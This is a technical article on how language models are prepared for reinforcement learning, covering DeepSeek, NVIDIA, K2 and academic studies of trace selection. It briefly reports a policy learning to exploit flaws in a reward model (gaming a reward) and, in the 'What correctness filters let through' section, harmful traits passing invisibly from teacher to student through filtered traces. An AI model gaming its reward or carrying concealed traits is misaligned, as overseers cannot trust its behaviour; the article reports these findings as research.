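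The comparison does not isolate the effect of imitation on RL. R1-Zero's training took 101,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia H800s, and R1's took 41,000. R1's training also included a reward for keeping its reasoning in one language. When DeepSeek tested this reward on a smaller model, coding scores fell slightly and mathematics scores stayed about the same. R1's lower scores in science and olympiad mathematics could come from shorter RL, the language reward, the style of the cold-start traces, or a mixture of these.

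### The second round of imitation

After the first RL stage, DeepSeek used the resulting model to sample several responses to each of a large set of questions. It kept the correct responses and removed traces with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. When simple rules could not check an answer, DeepSeek-V3 compared it with the reference answer. This produced about 600,000 reasoning samples. DeepSeek added about 200,000 samples on writing, factual questions, translation and similar tasks, many of them from the data it had used for DeepSeek-V3.

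The full set averages 5,355 tokens per sample and totals 4.3 billion tokens. DeepSeek started again from DeepSeek-V3-Base and trained it on this set for two to three passes. The first RL stage therefore influenced the final R1 only through the traces, much as in STaR, where each round also restarts from the original model. AIME accuracy still rose from 74.0% to 78.1%.

DeepSeek then ran a second RL stage of 1,700 steps on a mix of checkable problems and general requests. A separate model scored responses to the general requests for helpfulness and harmlessness. DeepSeek used those scores only in the last 400 steps, because with longer training on them the policy learned to exploit flaws in the scoring model.

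DeepSeek also fine-tuned six smaller Qwen and Llama models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on the same 800,000 samples to create the R1-Distill series. Because DeepSeek released R1 and the distilled models openly, any other developer could start from traces that had taken DeepSeek two RL runs to produce.

### Recipes with many specialists

Alibaba's Qwen3 was trained in much the same order as R1. *What Broke & Why* (2026) summarizes the training as four stages: a cold start on long reasoning traces, RL on checkable tasks, a stage that combines reasoning with direct answers, and a final stage of general RL.

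DeepSeek has since moved to a different design. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training a separate specialist for each field, such as mathematics, coding or tool use. Each specialist goes through SFT on data from its field, to give it "foundational capabilities", and then RL with GRPO. DeepSeek also trains separate specialists for different amounts of reasoning, using different length penalties. It then combines more than ten specialists into a single final model through on-policy distillation, which replaces the mixed RL stage of the previous version.

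In on-policy distillation, the student writes a response and a teacher assesses every token of it. NVIDIA trained a large model in a similar way, and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) gives the signal for the token at position t as

Aₜ = log qₜ − log pₜ

where qₜ is the teacher's probability for that token and pₜ is the probability under a recent copy of the student. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the signal is −2.30 and training makes the token less likely. If the teacher gives it 0.8, the signal is +0.47. A right-or-wrong reward supplies one number for a whole response, which may run to tens of thousands of tokens, while the teacher supplies one for each token. DeepSeek compares the two models' probabilities for every possible next token, because it found that estimates from the sampled token alone were noisy and often made training unstable.

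DeepSeek does not disclose the source or amount of the SFT data for its specialists. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), on a model of about 250 billion parameters from the Korean company Upstage, describes SFT, RL across many fields, twelve specialists and a final distillation, but leaves the data for the first two stages outside its scope. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 appears to follow a similar plan. Third-party research notes describe SFT, nine RL experts that differ in field and reasoning effort, and distillation from several teachers.

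In these designs, SFT before RL prepares specialists, most of which users never see. Any limits it places on a specialist's exploration can still affect the final model, because the final model learns from the RL-trained specialists.

### NVIDIA: millions of traces from other companies' models

NVIDIA publishes much more about its traces. For Nemotron 3 Ultra, it collected 1.8 million mathematics samples in which the teacher used tools and 1.9 million in which it did not, all from two versions of DeepSeek-V3.2. OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, whose parameters anyone can download, generated another 3.5 million traces for competitive programming. Models from MiniMax, Zhipu and Alibaba supplied traces for search, conversation and software repair.

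The SFT stage used about 224,000 long sequences, each packed with many samples, or about 70 billion tokens if every sequence was full. The larger of R1's SFT stages processed 9 to 13 billion tokens in total over two to three passes through its data.

Some reasoning traces are included to give RL a behaviour to refine. NVIDIA wanted its model to have a mode for reasoning at moderate length, so it included traces that GPT-OSS-120B had written in its own medium-effort mode, then used RL to optimise the new model's mode. A cold start similarly helps the model produce correct answers that RL can reinforce.

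For software repair, NVIDIA found that filtering for success was not enough, because many successful attempts contained habits it did not want the student model to copy. It removed attempts that kept cycling between editing and testing, left debugging commands in the final code, or edited files without running a test. It also removed attempts that used certain version-control commands, including ones that download code from elsewhere.

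The successor, Nemotron 3.5 Super, has 120 billion parameters and newer teachers. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) lists Kimi K3 for mathematics and science, DeepSeek V4 Pro for proofs, and Zhipu's GLM-5.2 for competitive programming. NVIDIA discarded every reasoning response shorter than 5,000 tokens to focus on long, multi-step solutions. The mathematics samples in R1's set averaged about 6,100 tokens, so the same rule would probably have removed many of them.

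NVIDIA also found that performance kept improving over several passes through the traces from the new teacher, Kimi K3. With DeepSeek V4 Pro as the main reasoning teacher for Nemotron 3 Ultra, performance levelled off after one pass. NVIDIA suggests that Kimi K3 writes denser reasoning, which a smaller student needs to see more than once. This is a guess, because the two students also differ in size. The two NVIDIA reports are also inconsistent about the earlier teacher, since the report on Ultra lists DeepSeek-V3.2 as the source of the mathematics traces.

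### Moving the preparation earlier

Before SFT, Nemotron 3.5 Super was mid-trained on 65.4 billion tokens for software work. NVIDIA's reason is that pretraining contains almost no examples of AI agents at work, and very long SFT carries the risk for later RL that Singhal and colleagues described. Most of the mid-training data was natural material, such as bug descriptions paired with their fixes. Agent traces made up 10% of the data, or about 6.5 billion tokens, which is more than R1's entire set of 800,000 samples contains.

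NVIDIA measured the effect by giving the model identical SFT with and without the mid-training. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, pass@1 rose from 6.4% to 10.4%. On SWE-bench Verified, which uses real bug reports, the result depended on the harness, the software that connects the model to its tools. The score barely changed under NVIDIA's usual harness (71.3% to 71.9%), but rose from 48.4% to 61.8% under Codex, where the model had been weakest. Mid-training therefore seems to have made existing skills work in more settings and helped with the longest tasks. NVIDIA says that this test has reliably predicted results after full post-training, but it took these measurements before RL, so we can't tell from them whether mid-training increased the gains from RL.

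The stage also lowered the model's score on a test of million-token documents from 79.9 to 33.5, and NVIDIA needed another 9 billion tokens of training to restore it.

The K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence moved SFT to the end, after RL. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes six models with 0.9 to 375 billion parameters. The largest was mid-trained on about 1.9 trillion tokens of long documents, reasoning, code and instructions, with agent traces included from the start. The team then ran RL directly from that checkpoint to train five experts, one each for search, office work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and following instructions (including when to decline to answer). It merged the experts by combining their parameters, which took a few minutes. Finally, it used SFT on demonstrations to fix remaining weaknesses, such as unfamiliar harness formats.

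This SFT used 330 billion tokens and took 8.6 days, compared with 4.7 days for RL, although the team describes the SFT as a targeted correction. The recipe shows that SFT need not come directly before RL, but not that RL can work without imitation, because the mid-training data already contained traces in the format the model would later use.

The smallest K2-Horizon model needed a different sequence. When the team applied its mathematics RL to a late mid-training checkpoint, the token entropy collapsed, so the team alternated between mathematics and coding RL. For the models with 3.7 and 7 billion parameters, coding RL worked better starting from a checkpoint already trained with mathematics RL than from the mid-trained model. RL in one field can thus prepare a model for RL in another.

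The recipes compare as follows:

| Model and stage | Source of traces | Amount | Position | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, cold start | R1-Zero, with rewriting | thousands of traces | before RL | readable reasoning in one language |
| DeepSeek-R1, second SFT | first RL stage; DeepSeek-V3 for other tasks | 800,000 samples, 4.3 billion tokens | between two RL stages | writing and general tasks as well as reasoning |
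| DeepSeek-V4, specialists | undisclosed | undisclosed | before each specialist's RL | basic ability in each field |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra, SFT | open-weight models from several companies | millions of traces, about 70 billion tokens | before RL | broad skills and control of reasoning length |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super, mid-training | mostly natural data, 10% agent traces | 65.4 billion tokens | before SFT and RL | long software tasks |
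| K2-Horizon 375B, mid-training | curated data with agent traces | 1.9 trillion tokens | directly before RL | long documents, reasoning, code, agent work |
| K2-Horizon 375B, SFT | demonstrations | 330 billion tokens | after RL | repair of remaining weaknesses |

The amount of training before reinforcement learning ranges from perhaps tens of millions of tokens to nearly two trillion, so evidence about one kind of preparation may not apply to another. The stated purposes also vary widely. Coverage is rarely among them, although a model that has learned to use tools or write long solutions will also produce more responses that earn reward.

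### Which laboratories can use which traces

Imitating a stronger model is the easiest approach for a developer whose own models trail the best available. NVIDIA, for example, could download teacher models that wrote better solutions than its own base models. Licences can still limit which traces a developer can use. NVIDIA kept only about 21,700 of the more than 97,000 research traces in one public collection, because the rest drew on sources not cleared for commercial use.

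A laboratory with the strongest model has no stronger model to learn from, but it can sample from its own and keep the traces that reach correct answers. This requires only computing time and a way to check answers. It yields no traces for problems the model never solves, the same limit that stopped STaR from improving further.

Traces from an earlier RL run can go beyond that limit, because RL may have raised the success rate on problems the model could not solve before. But the earlier run is expensive. DeepSeek estimates that R1-Zero's run cost $202,000, assuming a rental rate of $2 per chip-hour. This excludes the far larger cost of pretraining a base model strong enough to learn from RL. By comparison, making the SFT data for R1 cost about $10,000. A company that already has a reasoning model can reuse its traces to train the next generation at little extra cost.

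### Hidden reasoning and closed models

The strongest public models are closed. According to *CoT-Proxy* (2026), a developer who uses one through its API sees either a summary of its reasoning or none of it, because the provider encrypts the full text so that others cannot train on it. A developer can still collect questions and final answers, but SFT on those would train the student to skip the intermediate work that RL is supposed to build on. Penaloza and colleagues (2026), cited in *CoT-Proxy*, conclude that hidden reasoning breaks the standard method of distillation.

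*CoT-Proxy* describes a way to train an agent to imitate a closed teacher model whose reasoning is hidden. The teacher's actions, such as the commands it runs, are still visible. The method takes a student that can already reason, switches its reasoning off, and fine-tunes it on those actions alone. The student keeps the new behaviour when its reasoning is switched back on. The method suits long tasks with many visible steps, since a mathematics problem with one short answer offers much less to copy.

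Text from closed models can also reach a student by accident. DeepSeek says it pretrained DeepSeek-V3-Base only on ordinary web pages and e-books and did not deliberately add OpenAI's outputs in the final phase of pretraining. But it acknowledges that some of the web pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that the base model may have learned from them indirectly. Even R1-Zero, which was trained from this base model without SFT, may therefore have learned indirectly from OpenAI's models.

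OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish little about how they prepare their own models for RL. Most public information about this stage comes from developers that release their models' weights, but some of them, such as those behind DeepSeek-V4 and Solar Open 2, do not release the data. It is not publicly known whether the strongest closed models use a cold start of thousands of traces, a mid-training stage of trillions of tokens or something else.

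### What correctness filters let through

As with STaR, faulty reasoning can pass a check on the final answer, and so can odd habits and a teacher's style. NVIDIA's extra rules for software traces catch only faults that someone thought to look for, and some traits leave no sign that a reader could find. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud and colleagues (2025) gave a teacher model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it write number sequences with no apparent connection to owls. A student trained on those numbers became fonder of owls too. Harmful tendencies passed in the same way, including through reasoning traces filtered for correct answers. The effect appeared when teacher and student came from the same base model and generally failed when they did not. This suggests that hidden transfer is less likely when NVIDIA trains its own models on traces from DeepSeek or Moonshot than when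 a laboratory reuses traces from its own earlier RL runs. R1 is an example of the riskier case, since R1-Zero, DeepSeek-V3 and R1 were all trained from DeepSeek-V3-Base. Rewriting the cold-start traces would not necessarily have removed such traits, because DeepSeek-V3 did part of the rewriting.

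## Which traces make good preparation

Checking the final answer removes many bad traces, but it doesn't show which of the remaining ones will help RL. To find out, researchers have trained copies of one model on different sets of traces, run the same RL on each copy and compared the results. The experiments consistently show that the reasoning demonstrated in a trace has a large effect on later RL, but their results conflict on whether the trace's answer needs to be right.

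### Priming a model for the game of Countdown

*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) compared how two base models of the same size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, learned Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with low scores and went through the same 250 steps of PPO. At around step 30, Qwen's responses became much longer and its accuracy began to climb, while Llama improved slowly. Qwen eventually reached about 60% and Llama about 30%.

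Gandhi and colleagues looked for the cause in four behaviours. Verification means checking a result against the goal, for instance noticing that 8 × 35 is 280 and therefore too high. Backtracking means dropping a failed approach and trying another. Subgoal setting breaks a problem into smaller steps, and backward chaining works from the target towards the given numbers. A GPT-4o-mini classifier counted how often each occurred. Before any RL, Qwen showed all four far more often than Llama. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B showed more of them than the small Llama, but it also rarely backtracked. RL can only strengthen behaviour that occurs in successful rollouts, so it had few instances to strengthen in Llama.

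To test this explanation, they gave the models the missing behaviours. Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced five sets of traces, solving 1,200 Countdown games for each. It was allowed only to backtrack in one set, to backtrack and use one other behaviour in three sets, and to use all four behaviours in the last. The models trained for five passes on 1,000 traces from a set and then went through RL. Both improved substantially, and primed Llama matched or exceeded Qwen's original result. After priming with all four behaviours, RL made backtracking and verification more frequent and the other two less frequent.

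Priming also makes responses longer, and the extra length alone might help. Gandhi and colleagues therefore trained Llama on traces with no reasoning at all, and on traces filled with placeholder tokens to the same length as the four-behaviour set. In both cases Llama finished RL at about 30 to 35%, roughly the same as without priming. The empty traces harmed Qwen, because it stopped exploring the behaviours it already had.

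One version of the four-behaviour set contained only wrong solutions. Llama did as well after training on it as after training on correct solutions.

All five behaviour sets included backtracking, so the experiment does not show that any of the other three behaviours would be enough without it. The priming, the RL and the test also used the same game, Countdown. A follow-up experiment still tested on Countdown but used more general material for priming. Gandhi and colleagues examined 200,000 documents from OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages, and found that backtracking and verification were rare even there. They then had Qwen-2.5-32B rewrite documents as questions, thoughts and answers, producing one set of 8.3 million tokens that was rich in the four behaviours and a control set of the same size that had very few. Llama improved during RL about as much as Qwen had after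 training on the rich set, but improved little after training on the control set.

Something similar happens with tool use. *ASTER* (2026) divided 45,000 cold-start traces by how often the model called a tool, then ran the same RL after training on each subset. Traces with nine or more calls gave the best final accuracy, followed by the full set, traces with at most five calls, and finally traces with at most one. The subsets probably also differed in problem difficulty, but the order fits the idea that RL extends the habits the traces taught.

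### Sixty-four ways to solve a problem

RRV and colleagues varied the number of approaches that the traces demonstrate. They took the approaches, such as working backwards or first solving a simpler, analogous problem, from *How to Solve It*, George Pólya's guide to solving mathematical problems. For each approach, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct received a description and four worked examples, and wrote 128 solutions to every question in the GSM8K training set. A checker removed solutions with wrong answers. A reward model then picked the remaining solution that followed the approach most closely. This produced up to 64 different solutions to each of 7,112 questions, all written by the model that would be trained on them.

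The model was fine-tuned on these solutions, then trained with GRPO on a separate set of mathematics problems. The scores below are averages over six benchmarks, most of them from competitions.

| Preparation | Pass@64 before RL | Pass@64 after RL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.3% | 44.2% |
| One round of STaR | 46.3% | 45.7% |
| 2 approaches per question | 47.4% | 43.0% |
| 4 approaches | 47.0% | 44.0% |
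| 8 approaches | 46.8% | 44.1% |
| 16 approaches | 47.7% | 48.1% |
| 32 approaches | 48.0% | 45.2% |
| 64 approaches | 48.2% | 47.6% |

RL without preparation lowered pass@64 by two points. The model prepared with 16 approaches finished 3.9 points above plain RL but only 1.8 points above the untrained model, so part of its advantage comes from avoiding that loss. RL raised the prepared model's pass@1 from 11.3% to 18.4%, compared with 16.9% for plain RL, without reducing the number of problems it solved over many attempts.

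The benefit does not grow steadily with the number of approaches. Models prepared with two, four or eight approaches did no better at pass@64 than models trained with plain RL. RRV and colleagues suggest that 16 worked best because RL sampled groups of 16 rollouts, so one group could include most of the approaches the model had learned. They found some support for this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and groups of eight, where eight approaches gave the best results on three of four benchmarks. But this does not explain why 64 approaches beat 32. The reported margins of error appear to cover only repeated sampling from the finished models, not repeated training, so some of the unevenness may be chance.

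The table also mixes variety with quantity, because training on 16 solutions per question uses 16 times as many traces as training on one. A further experiment held the total at 7,408 traces, with one model trained on a single solution to each of 7,408 questions and another on 16 approaches to each of 463 questions. After RL, the second model did better at every k, by about 7% in relative terms.

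After RL, the model also seems to combine the approaches more often. GPT-4o-mini judged one solution to each of the 30 problems in AIME 2024 and found more than one approach in 7 solutions (23.3%) before RL and 17 (56.7%) afterwards. Combining approaches does not guarantee a correct answer. In the example that RRV and colleagues print, the model restates a probability problem, divides it into steps and tries an analogy, but arrives at 35/128 instead of the correct 115/256.

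Some of the 64 approaches are also hardly methods. One is an instruction to reason with determination and optimism, which changes the tone of a solution more than its mathematics.

### Whether the answers have to be right

RRV and colleagues also repeated their procedure with the correctness filter reversed, so that every trace followed one of the approaches but ended in a wrong answer. After RL, models trained on these traces scored lower on all six benchmarks than models trained with RL alone, and adding more approaches did not help. This appears to contradict the Countdown result, in which wrong solutions worked as well as correct ones.

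Both experiments used Llama-3.2-3B, so the choice of model explains little by itself, but they started from different versions. Gandhi and colleagues used the base version, which rarely checked its work or backtracked, so it had a lot to gain from traces that did. RRV and colleagues used the instruction-tuned version, which could already write step-by-step solutions, so it had less to learn from wrong traces, which could still harm it.

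A more likely explanation is that wrong traces contain different kinds of errors in the two tasks. In a Countdown game with the numbers 25, 30, 3 and 4 and the target 32, a player might try 30 + 25, see that 55 is too high, then try (30 − 25) × 4 + 3, get 23 and give up. The final answer is wrong, but every calculation and check is right. Training on this trace teaches the model a sound search method, even though this search stopped too early, and RL can then reward the searches that go on to succeed. GSM8K questions involve little search, so a wrong answer usually means that the model misread the question or miscalculated, and SFT makes that mistake more likely. Another difference is that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much stronger model than the one being trained, wrote the Countdown traces, whereas the small model produced the wrong GSM8K solutions itself.

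The tests differed as well. Gandhi and colleagues tested their model on the game it had practised throughout. RRV and colleagues prepared their model on grade-school questions, ran RL on another set and tested on six benchmarks, which gave them more chances to detect any damage.

Nobody has yet run the experiment that would separate these explanations. It would compare Countdown traces that search soundly but fail with traces that backtrack in the same way but contain false arithmetic. Until then, the evidence favours keeping the correctness filter for ordinary mathematics. For search problems, failed attempts may be worth keeping if the individual steps are valid.

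### How far one update moves a token

RRV and colleagues support their case for variety with a calculation about a single RL update. A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and a function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities. Suppose that the model samples a token with probability q, and the response earns advantage A. With learning rate η, the update raises that token's logit by ηA(1 − q) and lowers the logit of every other token j by ηA times its probability qⱼ. To a first approximation, the sampled token's probability then changes by

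Δq ≈ ηA · q · [(1 − q)² + Σ qⱼ²]

where the sum runs over all the other tokens.

If the model is nearly certain of one token (q = 1 − e, with e small), both terms in the brackets are of order e² and the change is roughly ηA · e². If the model divides its probability equally among N tokens, the change is ηA · (1/N)(1 − 1/N). With e = 0.01, the first expression gives 0.0001ηA. With N = 4, the second gives 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875ηA, which is 1,875 times as much. Fine-tuning on several solutions to the same question should lead the model to divide its probability among several tokens where the solutions diverge.

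The same calculation applies to failures. If one of four equally likely tokens leads to a wrong answer and A is −1, that token loses 0.1875η and the other three gain 0.0625η each, so the model becomes more likely to try another approach it has learned. A model that assigns 99% probability to the failed token barely changes. RRV and colleagues suggest that this shift towards alternatives is how RL comes to combine several approaches in one response. The formula covers only a single token, though, so applying it to a whole chain of reasoning is an interpretation.

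The comparison also leaves out the most important case for a confident model, in which it samples an unlikely token and succeeds. If the remaining 1% belongs to a single alternative token, putting q = 0.01 into the formula gives a change of about 0.0196ηA, nearly 200 times the e² figure. A confident model can therefore learn from a rare success, but it samples the alternative only once in 100 attempts on average.

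A one-step analysis also cannot show whether all four options will survive hundreds of updates. If early successes raise one token's probability to 0.4 and leave the others at 0.2, the model samples that token twice as often as any other. Each success also raises its probability slightly more, by 0.192ηA compared with 0.176ηA for any other token. Failures lower it in the same way, so the outcome depends on the rewards, which the formula takes as given. Real updates also change parameters that all positions share, whereas the calculation treats the logits at one position as if training could adjust them separately.

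### Selecting for variety

In a larger study, *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization*, Zhang, Wu and Li (2026) tested variety while holding the number of traces constant. They call the sequence of steps in a solution its route. Fixed rules label the steps in each trace and convert their types, order and frequency into a list of numbers, so the distance between two lists roughly measures how much the routes differ. From one pool of correct traces, they built a diverse set by repeatedly adding, within each cluster, the trace farthest from those already selected. For comparison, they took the same number of similar traces from a single dense region of the pool.

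OLMo3-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, solved many more puzzles after identical RL if its SFT had used the diverse set. Its pass@8 was 16.9 points higher on puzzle types that were absent from SFT, even though both versions then trained on those types during RL. Across all puzzles, the diverse version solved 1,133 questions that the other missed and missed only 53 that the other solved. Each version was trained only once, but the gap is large.

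The similar set is deliberately narrow, however, and no developer would choose it, so comparisons with random selection and four other selection methods are a better guide to the practical gain. On three public collections of traces, selecting for varied routes raised average scores after RL by 1.2% to 10.8% in relative terms. The method needs no calls to a language model, and took about three hours to sort through roughly two million traces on ordinary processors.

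Zhang and colleagues also examined the models before RL to find the cause. They sampled eight answers to each of 64 mathematics problems and counted the problems with both right and wrong answers, which are the ones RL can learn from. The model trained on diverse traces had mixed results on 54.7% of the problems, compared with 46.9% for the model trained on similar traces, although it was slightly less accurate on average. The difference is five problems, so it is only weak support, but it illustrates how the less accurate of two models can be the better starting point for RL.

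Several teachers can supply this variety. Qwen3-4B-Base learned from puzzle solutions written by either one teacher or twelve, with the same total number of traces, and then went through RL on mathematics. Its pass@1 on MATH-500, a sample of 500 competition problems, was 34.1% with one teacher and 65.1% with twelve. Variety may not explain the whole gap, because a single teacher can also be a poor match for the student. One teacher can still be enough, since when a single Qwen model wrote every candidate trace, choosing varied traces raised average pass@8 after RL by 3.4 to 6.2 points over choosing similar ones.

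### The model's own traces and a teacher's

RRV and colleagues compared the model's own 16 approaches with 16 traces per question from QwQ-32B, a much stronger reasoning model from Alibaba. They measured variety with the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct items a collection contains. For 16 traces, it ranges from 1 (all identical) to 16 (nothing in common). The model's own traces scored 13.81 and QwQ-32B's scored 10.95. After RL, the model trained on its own traces had a better pass@64 and a similar or better pass@1. The model trained on QwQ-32B's traces wrote long, repetitive responses.

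The two sets of traces differ in more than which model wrote them. The small model wrote its traces with 16 different sets of instructions, while the teacher, QwQ-32B, apparently answered without them. It might have produced equally varied solutions if RRV and colleagues had asked for them. The RL stage also cut off responses at 3,072 tokens, which would penalise a student that had picked up a long-winded style. The Vendi score compares numerical summaries of the text, so two solutions that use the same method can count as different because their tone differs.

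Other work finds that small students have trouble learning from strong teachers. Li, Yue and colleagues reported in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (2025) that small students learn better from short solutions. *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (2026) summarises this finding, along with evidence that even a small amount of data with long solutions can sharply reduce their performance. *From Solver Trajectories to Teaching Trajectories* (2026) cites experiments in which training on shorter, simpler traces worked better than directly imitating the strongest reasoning models.

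*Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (Yang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) has the widest comparison of teachers. Eleven teachers each solved the same 5,000 mathematics problems, and five base models were trained on each teacher's solutions. The scores below are averages over four mathematics benchmarks and cover five of the teachers and two of the students.

| Teacher | Teacher's own score | Qwen-2.5-3B after SFT | Qwen-3-14B after SFT |
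|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) | 91.1 | 29.6 | 77.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.3 | 22.9 | 66.7 |
| QwQ-32B | 85.2 | 33.0 | 77.4 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 82.5 | 34.2 | 74.6 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus (14 billion) | 72.7 | 18.2 | 54.1 |

The smallest student learned most from an eight-billion-parameter teacher, scoring almost five points higher than it did with R1. The largest student did slightly better with R1 than with that small teacher. A teacher's size and accuracy didn't predict how well its students would do, and neither did any simple rule about model families. The two GPT-OSS models were poor teachers for all five students, and Yang and colleagues suspect that the models' reasoning style was too unfamiliar. NVIDIA nevertheless used millions of programming traces from GPT-OSS-120B to train Nemotron 3 Ultra. That student was far larger than any in the study and the subject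 was different, so the choice may have been good.

Yang and colleagues propose a measure that predicts which traces will suit a student. A trace that the student would almost certainly have written anyway has little to teach. One that looks nothing like the student's own output is hard to absorb. The measure therefore combines two properties of each token under the student's probabilities. Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the token's probability, and rank is its position when all possible tokens are sorted from most to least probable. The rank-surprisal ratio of a trace is

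RSR = (sum of ranks) / (sum of surprisals)

and lower values are better. A token with a probability of 0.1 that is still the student's second choice contributes a rank of 2 and a surprisal of 2.3, a ratio of 0.87. An obvious token, with rank 1 and a probability of 0.9, has a ratio of 9.5. A bizarre one, with rank 300 and a probability of 0.0001, has a ratio of about 33. The best traces are thus full of tokens that the student would not usually pick but would readily consider.

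Across the eleven teachers, the ratio had an average rank correlation of 0.86 with the students' scores after SFT. Average surprisal alone predicted these scores less well. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the most familiar traces came from Magistral-Small, yet they led to a lower score than somewhat less familiar ones from Qwen-3-8B. If the same holds for preparation, a model's own traces are easy to learn but too familiar. The instructions RRV and colleagues used may have worked because they made the model write solutions it could produce but normally would not. However, Yang and colleagues stopped after SFT, and a student's score at that point may not predict its score after RL.

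Short traces are not always better either. *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) compares two Qwen3-8B teachers with almost the same accuracy, one of them trained with a length penalty to be concise. The student reached 58.96% with the ordinary teacher and 56.88% with the concise one. The likely reason is that a smaller model may need intermediate steps that a stronger one can skip. This method uses the teacher to guide the student during RL, so the result bears only indirectly on preparation, but the same reason applies there.

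### Why perfect solutions do not teach backtracking

The most concise solution to a problem goes straight to the answer, with no wrong turns. In *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models*, Wei and Kim (2026) prove that in a simple model of reasoning, such solutions leave out something essential, which is how to come back from a wrong turn. In this model, reasoning means finding a path through a network of points. The path starts at a source and soon reaches a fork with W branches, only one of which leads to the target. Each branch has K stages in a row, and L parallel edges connect the two ends of each stage. The policy chooses its next edge based only on the edge it has just used and the direction it was going. It cannot tell in advance which branch is right, so it has to enter one, reach the end and come back if the target is not there.

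The pretrained policy has learned which edges connect and chooses among them with equal probability. SFT then trains it on shortest paths from the source to the target. Because these paths only move forward, the policy learns to continue forward with near certainty, but SFT leaves its probabilities unchanged when it is moving backward. When it has crossed a stage backward and reached the near end, one edge continues towards the fork and L edges lead into the stage again, so it continues towards the fork with a probability of only 1/(L + 1). Otherwise, it follows its training forward to the dead end and has to start back again.

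With L = 5 and K = 3, the equations in the proof give an average of about 1,580 steps to return from the end of a wrong branch to the fork, while the direct way back takes seven steps. Each additional stage multiplies the average by a little more than seven. In general, the search takes time of order W·Lᴷ, which grows exponentially with the length of the branches.

RL changes this because the policy's own attempts include wrong branches. Wei and Kim reward reaching the target and penalize every step. The policy then learns to keep going forward on the way in and to keep going back on the way out, which reduces the search time to order W·K. They also prove that SFT can achieve the same result with traces from the RL-trained policy, because those traces include the retreats. The failure therefore comes from the choice of traces, not from imitation itself.

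This fits DeepSeek's choice of R1-Zero's traces, including their false starts, for R1's cold start, and the Countdown experiments, where traces with backtracking let Llama catch up with Qwen. But the proof simplifies a great deal. Every choice in the model has its own parameter, so training on forward moves cannot affect backward ones, whereas in a neural network it could. The RL analysis also uses exact averages over all possible rollouts, with no limit on their length, so finding a first success is not a problem.

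Wei and Kim also compare SFT with RL as alternatives but do not analyse SFT followed by RL. In their network, RL could probably repair the damage if rollouts had no length limit. With a limit, a policy trained on shortest paths would succeed mainly when it happened to choose the right branch first. Those successes contain no backtracking, so RL would have little backtracking to reinforce.

A model needs traces with some backtracking to learn how to recover from failed steps, but the right amount varies. *How Much Backtracking is Enough?* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct before RL on puzzle traces generated by search algorithms, with a controlled number of backtracks. The best number depended on the puzzle's difficulty, and too many could be counterproductive. *From Solver Trajectories to Teaching Trajectories* points to a possible reason, which is that a long record of failed steps can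 mislead the model. In experiments it cites, the share of failed steps in a trace predicted accuracy better than the trace's length did, and removing the failed steps improved the reasoning that followed.

### Which skills and problems the traces should cover

Traces can show good habits and still omit a skill that the model will need. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of such omissions with 24 functions that transform strings, combined into problems of two or three steps. In one experiment, the SFT traces left out four of the functions, while RL used all 24. The omission made almost no difference on combinations that the model had practised. On new three-step combinations, RL did not make up for the missing skills, and accuracy after RL was 36%, compared with 55% when the traces had covered every function.

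Kong and colleagues compared four arrangements of SFT and RL problems. Results on new combinations of skills were best when the two stages had no combinations in common, and weakest when the SFT problems included all of the RL problems. This suggests using traces to introduce every skill, in combination with others, and using RL for problems that the model has not seen solved.

In *Beyond Corrected Actions* (2026), a four-billion-parameter NVIDIA model learned to imitate a stronger model's solutions to a set of agent tasks, then went through RL on the same tasks. It earned more reward during training than a model without this preparation, but did no better on new tasks. The researchers suspect that it had learned patterns specific to the training tasks, which RL then amplified. Using the same tasks in both stages cannot be the whole explanation, because another version of the model, which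 prepared on those tasks by learning from written critiques, did about 5% better on new tasks after RL than either of the others.

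## How wider coverage helps reinforcement learning, and how much preparation pays

The trace sets compared so far led to different results after RL largely because they changed which responses the model was likely to sample. Theorists have worked out how much extra sampling RL needs when coverage is poor. Experiments are needed to determine whether traces add new solutions or only make those the model could already produce more likely, and how much preparation is worthwhile.

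### What poor coverage costs

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, compare the model at the start of RL, π₀, with the best policy that RL could reach from it, π*. "Best" means the highest average reward after subtracting β times the policy's divergence from π₀, a penalty for drifting too far. Their coverage coefficient is the largest ratio between the two policies, over all problems x and responses y:

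C = max π*(y|x) / π₀(y|x)

C is roughly the number of responses the starting model must write before it gets a high reward by chance. For example, suppose a single problem has a reward of 1 or 0 and one correct response, which the starting model writes with a probability of 1 in 2,000. With β = 0.1, the best policy gives that response 92% of the time, and C is about 1,830. If training on traces first raises the starting probability to 1 in 50, C falls to about 50.

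Foster and colleagues prove that an algorithm that learns by sampling from the model needs at least on the order of C samples, unless the penalty is so strong that the best policy stays close to the starting one. The full bound is on the order of the smaller of C and e^(R/β), where R is the largest possible reward. The proof covers a simplified model in which RL adjusts only the weights of a final layer.

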